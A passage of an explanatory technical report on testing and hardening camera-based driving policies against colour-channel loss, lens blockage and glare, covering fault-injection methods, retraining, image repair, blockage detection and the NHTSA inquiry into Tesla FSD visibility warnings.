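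A second planner, trained from the start without cameras, can separate the effect of losing information from the effect of being misled by blank images. Suppose it has an error of 0.8 metres, while the ordinary planner has an error of 2.8 metres with blank images. Both planners had the same information, so the extra 2 metres must have come from the blank images misleading the ordinary planner.

Removing the speed input raises the same difficulty. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, setting VAD's speed input to zero greatly increased its error, but zero is also the correct input for a stationary car. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a planner given zero plans to stay put, its average error over three seconds is 20 metres. The increase is therefore evidence that VAD uses its speed input, but it does not show how well VAD would drive if the speed were unknown.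 Training a planner with a separate "speed unknown" input would test that more directly.

The distance between past positions also shows how fast the car was moving. When training Auto-JEPA, Yang and colleagues therefore masked the car's past positions along with the matching camera frames. They did this with a probability of 0.3, masking one to three of the planner's four frames each time. Auto-JEPA was thus trained with up to three frames missing, but not with all four missing.

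How much a plan changes also depends on what the car is doing. In one stop-and-go scene, Auto-JEPA's original plan moved the car only 0.17 metres. Hiding vehicles changed this plan less than it did in other scenes, which the researchers attribute to the limited movement. A small change in such a scene is therefore weak evidence that the planner ignores other vehicles. Results are easier to compare between scenes with similar speeds and planned distances.

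### Missing colour or unfamiliar colour?

Removing blue slightly increases the brightness contrast between a yellow line and grey asphalt, while removing green greatly reduces it. Yet Shen and colleagues found that their steering network did about equally badly whichever of the two channels was removed. The network may have used colour differences that require blue, or it may have done badly because the altered colours were unlike those in its training images.

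If good steering requires information that only the blue channel provides, no replacement values for that channel can restore it. If the error comes mainly from an unfamiliar tint, more natural replacement values should remove most of it. The steering depends on the blue values in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that colour itself matters. The network's score fell by about 30 points when Shen's group set the saturation to zero, even though this increases the brightness contrast between a yellow line and the road. Blue also separates yellow paint from white. However, zero saturation makes many coloured objects brighter as well as grey, so the drop may not come entirely from missing colour.

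Shen's hue test supports the other explanation. The group moved every pixel's hue towards one end of the scale while keeping its saturation and value. Both ends of the scale are red, so at full strength a yellow line of (220, 190, 40) becomes about (220, 40, 40). The line's brightness falls to 94, just below the road's 100, so almost all of the brightness contrast disappears. Yet the network scored about 51%, compared with 43% when blue was blanked, probably because changing the hue leaves grey asphalt grey, while blanking blue tints the whole road. The comparison assumes yellow paint, since white paint has no hue and would remain visible.

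Retraining provides stronger evidence. After Shen's group trained a network on many altered images, including ones with changed colour channels, it scored 89.1% with blue blanked and 90.0% with green blanked. Neither channel was therefore essential on that road, though many of the test frames closely resembled training frames. The original network could still have learned to depend on blue. Unfamiliar colours probably explain more of its poor score than missing information does, but the tests do not measure exactly how much each contributed.

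The real-car results of Lambertenghi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their network coped with greyscale but crashed with stronger false colour, which does not necessarily remove any information.

Even so, the crashes do not prove that the network reacted to colour itself. Converting an image to greyscale preserves the usual weighted brightness, but swapping or inverting channels changes it. A network that used only brightness could therefore fail on false-colour images and drive well in greyscale.

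### Four tests that separate the explanations

Replacing the blue channel can cause driving errors because the policy loses information or because the replacement value tints the image. To tell which, the tester fills the channel with 0, with 255, with the dataset's average blue, and with the average of red and green. Similar errors with all four fills suggest that the missing information is the cause, while large errors with only 0 and 255 suggest the tint is. Shen's scores for blue were nearly equal with 0 and 255, but both are extreme values, so testing the two more natural fills would settle the question.

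In **shuffling between frames**, the tester takes blue from another frame of the same recording and keeps red and green in place. The blue values are then realistic, but they no longer match the scene. If steering stays the same across many frames, the policy probably does not need blue in those scenes.

A change in steering after a channel swap is harder to interpret, because the borrowed channel can contain a ghost of another lane line. The direction of the change helps distinguish reliance on the channel from a general disturbance. Suppose the tester puts the blue channel from a left bend into a frame showing a right bend. If the policy takes its direction partly from blue, it should steer further left than it did on the original frame. If blue from a right bend is put into a left-bend frame, it should steer further right. A general disturbance would be unlikely to shift the steering towards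 the borrowed bend in both cases. The test should use bends because lane lines nearly coincide across frames of straight road.

**Keeping the brightness.** The tester first replaces blue with the average of red and green, then adds the same amount to all three channels to restore the original brightness:

B′ = (R + G)/2, δ = 0.114(B − B′)

(R″, G″, B″) = (R + δ, G + δ, B′ + δ)

The yellow line (220, 190, 40) becomes about (201, 171, 186), with its brightness unchanged at 182. The grey road and white paint do not change. The difference in the blue channel between the line and a white of (220, 220, 220) falls from 180 to 34. If steering gets worse, loss of brightness contrast cannot be the reason. The line's pinkish colour may still be unfamiliar to the policy, so this test works best alongside the others.

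**Retraining without the channel.** The tester trains several new policies with the blue channel replaced in the same way in training and testing, and several others on full-colour images. Hooker's group trained five networks per condition to allow for chance differences, and five is a sensible minimum here too. The brightness-preserving version above is unsuitable for this test because the restored brightness still contains some information from the original blue channel.

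### What each pattern of results allows

Each effect in the table should be larger than the difference between two clean runs. The conclusions apply only to the scenes tested.

| Result | Conclusion it allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a feature changes steering much more than controls of the same shape, with several fills | The policy relies on the feature or on something hidden with it | Which part of the hidden area matters |
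| Feature masks and control masks have similar effects | The policy reacts to masking in general | Whether it also uses the feature |
| Black fill changes steering, but a natural fill does not | The policy is sensitive to the black fill | Whether another feature replaced the hidden one |
| Hiding either of two features does little, but hiding both does much more than two control masks | The policy can use one feature in place of the other | Whether it normally combines them |
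| Blank cameras hardly change the path | Other inputs or memory are enough in these scenes | Whether the policy needs its cameras in harder scenes |
| Blank cameras cause larger errors than a policy trained without cameras makes | The blank images mislead the policy | How much it normally relies on the images |
| Steering follows a channel borrowed from another bend | The policy takes direction partly from that channel | Whether it could steer well without the channel |
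| The original policy fails without a channel, but retrained policies succeed | The task does not require the channel | Whether the original relied on it or reacted to the fill |
| Retrained policies also fail, while the original drives well on clean images | The original probably uses information from the channel | Whether a better training method would succeed without it |

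## Training against camera faults and detecting them

If a policy drives badly with a blanked channel or a muddy lens, its developers can retrain it on altered images, repair each image before the policy receives it, or detect the fault and have the car respond by slowing down, cleaning the lens or handing control to the driver.

### Training on the worst version of each fault

Shen and colleagues retrained their steering network on the nine colour, blur, noise and distortion effects they had used to test it. They prepared a copy of the training images at every level of every effect, then ran this loop:

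1. Measure the network's mean accuracy at each level, using validation images.
2. For each effect, pick the level with the lowest score.
3. Combine the nine chosen copies with the clean training images.
4. Train the network on this mixture for a fixed number of passes.
5. Return to step 1 until the network is accurate enough or the loop reaches its limit.
6. Train on clean images alone, but stop if the overall validation score on clean and altered images starts to fall.

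Steps 1 to 5 are a "min-max" procedure:

max over θ of [min over p of MA(θ, U(p))]

Here θ is the network's weights, p is the chosen levels, U(p) is the mixture of images and MA is mean accuracy. The inner step finds the most harmful levels, and the outer step adjusts the weights to handle them. For a network trained only on clean images, the loop would pick red at 255 over red at 0, because the score at 255 is lower. Once the network can handle that level, another level of red may become the most harmful.

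The table gives scores at the strongest level on the SullyChen road, with the gain over the clean-trained network.

| Alteration | Used in training | Score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 0 | Yes | 88.6% | 35.4 |
| Green at 0 | Yes | 90.0% | 45.8 |
| Blue at 0 | Yes | 89.1% | 46.1 |
| Value at 255 | Yes | 76.4% | 37.0 |
| Frost | No | 80.1% | 28.9 |
| Snow | No | 76.7% | 21.4 |
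| Fog | No | 56.1% | 8.0 |

With a channel at 0, the network steered about as well as it had on clean images before, but it had trained on these same channel faults, at the same levels and on the same road. Simulated frost, snow and fog are a harder test because they were new to the network, and heavy fog still caused large errors. The average over all 35 unfamiliar test sets looks better, at 82.9%, but those sets include pixelation, which had hardly affected even the network trained only on clean images.

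Training on all the altered images at once, or simple mixing, raised the average score on single effects by 20.0 points, almost as much as the loop's 20.7. The gain reached 23.9 points when Shen's group also gave the network a fourth input channel, calculated with a Fourier transform, that describes coarse and fine patterns in the image. The loop helped more with combined effects, where it gained 17.7 points without the extra channel, compared with 12.0 for simple mixing. A developer worried about losing one colour channel could reasonably start with simple mixing.

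Training on a few faults gave little protection against others. When Shen's group trained only on changes to the value channel, the score on unfamiliar effects rose by 1.6 points. Adding blue and blur brought the gain to 2.8 points, and training on all nine effects brought it to 13.8.

Retraining can also worsen steering on clean images. On a large set of Honda recordings, the clean score fell by 7.4 points after the loop alone, and by 2.6 points when the final clean-only stage followed. A retrained policy therefore needs new tests on both clean and faulty images.

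### Mud, raindrops and glare on a real street

Lambertenghi and colleagues used a simpler method to retrain the steering network in their Passat. They made one altered copy of each of about 292,000 training images, choosing the effect and severity at random, and trained on the originals and copies together. They then compared the original and retrained networks on the full 450-metre street, with real raindrops, sun glare and mud on the windscreen.

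Each network drove three times in each condition, for a total of 30 runs. The cross-track errors in the last column cover only the stretch that both networks completed.

| Condition | Original: runs completed | Retrained: runs completed | Cross-track error, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 → 1.02 m |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 → 1.21 m |
| Mud | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 → 1.34 m |
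| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 → 1.12 m |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 → 1.47 m |

Three successes in one condition are weak evidence, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. But across mud, glare and raindrops, the retrained network succeeded nine times and the original failed nine times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The group also alternated the two networks, so changes in the light or the parked cars should not have favoured either one.

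The original network failed with real raindrops, although it had completed a shorter section of the street with simulated raindrops at full strength. The simulated drops were evidently a poor guide to the real ones. Training on a wide mixture of crude effects still helped with real rain, so altered images can be useful for training even when they are too unrealistic to predict failures.

Some of the improvement may have come from the additional training rather than the altered images, because the retrained network also drove slightly better in normal conditions. Testing a third network, given the same amount of extra training on clean images, would settle this. Both networks were trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons. The road trials included no channel fault, so it is unknown whether the retrained network would still crash with false colour.

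### Tolerating a fill without giving up the feature

A network can score highly with green at 0 and still rely on green. Suppose a policy estimates the direction of a bend separately from red and green and averages the two estimates, but uses red alone when green is constant across the image. On a bend that needs 10° of left steering, it steers correctly with green at 0, 255 or any other constant value.

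Now the tester replaces the green channel with one from an image of a bend that needs 10° of steering to the right. The two estimates cancel out, and the policy steers straight ahead. It relied on green all along but had also learned to recognise a blank channel. Shen's scores cannot distinguish such a policy from one that ignores green, so they show that a policy tolerates the tested fills, not that it has stopped relying on green.

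Shen's group also present heat maps in which the retrained network responds more to the road ahead and less to scattered areas. The maps cover only a few selected images and have no control masks, so they are weak evidence that retraining changed which features the network uses.

A fill that was absent from training tests tolerance more strictly. If training used fills of 0 and 255, for example, a tester could fill the channel with its average value or swap red and blue.

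Removing a policy's reliance on green is not always desirable. Training with borrowed green channels would push the policy to ignore green even when the camera works, so it would lose useful information about lane paint and traffic lights. If a car's camera rarely fails, a policy that uses all three channels and copes with losing one is usually better.

### Repairing the image before the policy receives it

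Image repair leaves the driving policy unchanged and passes camera images through a second network before they reach it. Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated Donkey Car in *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*. Their most successful version used CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn damaged images into clean ones and another to do the reverse. An image passed through both should come back unchanged, which discourages the networks from altering the scene.

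The group added a penalty based on driving. For a clean image y, its damaged version ŷ, the driving policy h and the repair network r, the penalty is

|h(y) − h(r(ŷ))|

The repair network therefore learns to restore what the policy uses to choose its steering and throttle commands, even if the picture looks imperfect to a person. Training it this way requires a clean and a damaged version of the same image, which CycleGAN does not normally need.

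In the configuration below, the group trained the repair network on darkness, random black and white pixels, and rain. They also retrained a policy on the same three effects for comparison. The figures are root mean squared cross-track errors in metres.

| Images | Original policy | Retrained policy | Repair, then original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Darkness | 3.06 | 1.63 | 1.35 |
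| Black and white pixels | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Rain | 2.26 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| Fog, not in training | 1.14 | 2.34 | 1.09 |
| Snow, not in training | 2.12 | 2.25 | 1.83 |

Repair more than halved the error in darkness, but it reduced the error in fog and snow, which were unseen during repair, by only 11%, from 1.70 to 1.51 metres. Sobolewski and colleagues list "unseen" errors of 2.13 metres for the original policy and 1.51 metres with repair, a reduction of 29%. Comparing these two figures overstates the benefit, because the first covers all five effects, which were all new to the original policy, and the second covers only fog and snow.

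Retraining on three effects doubled the policy's error in fog. This is another reason to also test a retrained policy on faults it was not trained on.

A repair network can also fit one policy too closely. When the group placed the same repair network in front of the retrained policy, the error across all conditions was 1.93 metres, compared with 1.39 metres with the original policy. Updating the driving policy could therefore require retraining the repair network. Some versions of the network also increased the error on clean images. One that used pix2pix, a related method that learns from matched pairs, raised it from 1.55 to 2.65 metres. The group suggests adding a detector so that only damaged images go through repair.

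The study describes the repair as real-time but gives no delay in milliseconds. If repair took 50 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 0.7 metres before the policy received the image. A tester can measure the harm from the delay alone by giving the policy clean, unrepaired images with the same delay.

None of the five effects removes a colour channel or hides a region completely. A repair network could often estimate missing blue values well from red, green and the rest of the scene, but it can only generate something plausible for a region hidden by opaque mud. If most of its training images showed empty road, it may fill in empty road where there is a pedestrian and remove the only sign that part of the view was missing. The system should therefore record which pixels the network generated.

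### Detecting a blocked lens

A blockage detector produces a mask of the damaged area, much like the masks a tester uses to create the damage. NVIDIA's Bajpayee describes ClearSightNet, an older network that labels a region "occlusion" if it contains no usable information, for example because of mud, snow or blinding sun, and "reduced visibility" if rain, glare or fog has degraded the view without blocking it. The network also outputs the affected share of the image.

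The network takes about 0.7 or 1.3 milliseconds per frame, depending on the graphics processor, so checking six cameras one after another would take less than 8 milliseconds. Bajpayee suggests that a car could use the result to refuse to start automated driving, ask the driver to clean the lens or windscreen, or place less confidence in what the camera detects. The description gives no rates of missed blockages or false alarms, so readers can't judge from it how reliable the check is.

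The affected share can be misleading because a small blockage may hide something important. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 800 pixels and delivers an 800 × 264 image. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 40 metres away, fills about

(800 × 1.7 / 40) × (800 × 0.5 / 40) = 34 × 10 = 340 pixels

or 0.16% of the image. An alarm that triggers when 5% of the image is blocked would ignore a patch large enough to hide the pedestrian. It is safer to set a much lower limit for the area around the car's planned path than for the sky.

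### A sunset that resembles a lost channel

Simple statistics can reveal a lost colour channel, even though it leaves no damaged region to outline. One check calculates blue's share of the total colour values and raises an alarm if it falls below 15%. Another divides the standard deviation of the blue values across the image by that of the green values. The invented figures below compare the two checks.

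| Image | Average red, green, blue | Blue share | Blue spread ÷ green spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | 100, 105, 110 | 35% | 0.95 |
| Sunset | 150, 95, 35 | 12.5% | 0.34 |
| Midday, blue at 0 | 100, 105, 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Midday, blue at 255 | 100, 105, 255 | 55% | 0 |
| Midday, blue at its average | 100, 105, 110 | 35% | 0 |
| Midday, red and blue swapped | 110, 105, 100 | 32% | 1.05 |

The first check gives a false alarm at sunset and misses a channel stuck at 255 or at its average. Lowering the limit to 5% would prevent the false alarm, but not the misses. The second check, set to raise an alarm below 0.05, raises none at sunset and detects all three constant fills. It still misses the swap, because swapped channels contain as much detail as before. It may also raise a false alarm in a tunnel with deep orange lamps, where the camera works but there is almost no blue light to record.

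Comparing two cameras' views of the same stretch of road offers a further check. A sunset should reduce blue in both images, while a fault in one camera should make their colours differ. This comparison cannot detect a fault that affects both cameras in the same way, such as swapped colour channels in shared software.

At 30 frames per second, a check that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 produces about 11 false alarms per hour. Requiring ten suspicious frames in a row removes most isolated errors and delays detection by only a third of a second, but it does not prevent false alarms from a sunset, which lasts for thousands of frames.

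### Slowing down, cleaning the lens or handing over

Slowing down suits haze, which shortens the distance at which the policy can detect obstacles. A car can stop within a visible distance d if its speed v satisfies

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

where t is the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With 50 metres of visibility, a one-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s², the limit is about 17.9 m/s, or 64 km/h.

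An opaque patch is harder to deal with. If a car and a cyclist approach the same point at steady speeds on straight paths, the cyclist stays at roughly the same place in the image and grows larger. Mud there can therefore hide the cyclist until shortly before the collision. Slowing down changes the geometry and reduces the force of any impact, but it does not restore the view. The car needs another camera that covers the area, a clean lens or a driver who is paying attention.

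Cleaning the lens removes mud, but it cannot repair a crack or a faulty colour channel. A car should therefore rerun the blockage check after cleaning and choose another response if the damage remains.

Handing control to the driver works only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose glare blinds the camera of a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 64 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 2.9 seconds. If the system takes two seconds to detect the glare and alert the driver, the driver has 0.9 seconds to look up, understand the danger and start braking.

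### The US inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-supervised, camera-based assistance system. The inquiry focuses on late warnings. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced a system for detecting degraded camera performance when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

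NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. In some, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected one. Tesla later developed an update to the detection system and estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine is not a reliable basis for a crash rate.

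In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles and is required before the agency can seek a recall (Malay Mail, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes*, 2026). The upgrade is not a finding that the system is defective. The inquiry focuses on glare, fog and airborne dust, so it provides little evidence about mud on a lens and none about a lost colour channel.

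In July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, and what the car does with its brakes and steering at that point. It also asked for alarm thresholds and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases.

NHTSA also asks whether changes that prevented unnecessary braking made the system miss more cases of poor visibility, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A detector that recognises glare in time could still fail as a safety measure if the driver does not notice the alert.

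Tesla has continued to change how FSD drives in bad weather. The November 2026 release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list improved speed handling in "inclement weather" but give no figures, so the effect on safety in poor visibility is unclear.

Fault injection can measure most of the timings NHTSA asks about, because the tester knows the exact frame in which the fault began. In a simulator, the tester can start a blockage 150 metres before a stationary vehicle and log when the detector reacts, when the alert appears and when the car begins to slow. To measure false alarms, the tester must also run the same detector on many hours of driving without camera faults, including sunsets and tunnels. Testing the alert requires human drivers in a driving simulator, since the log does not show when a driver noticed it.
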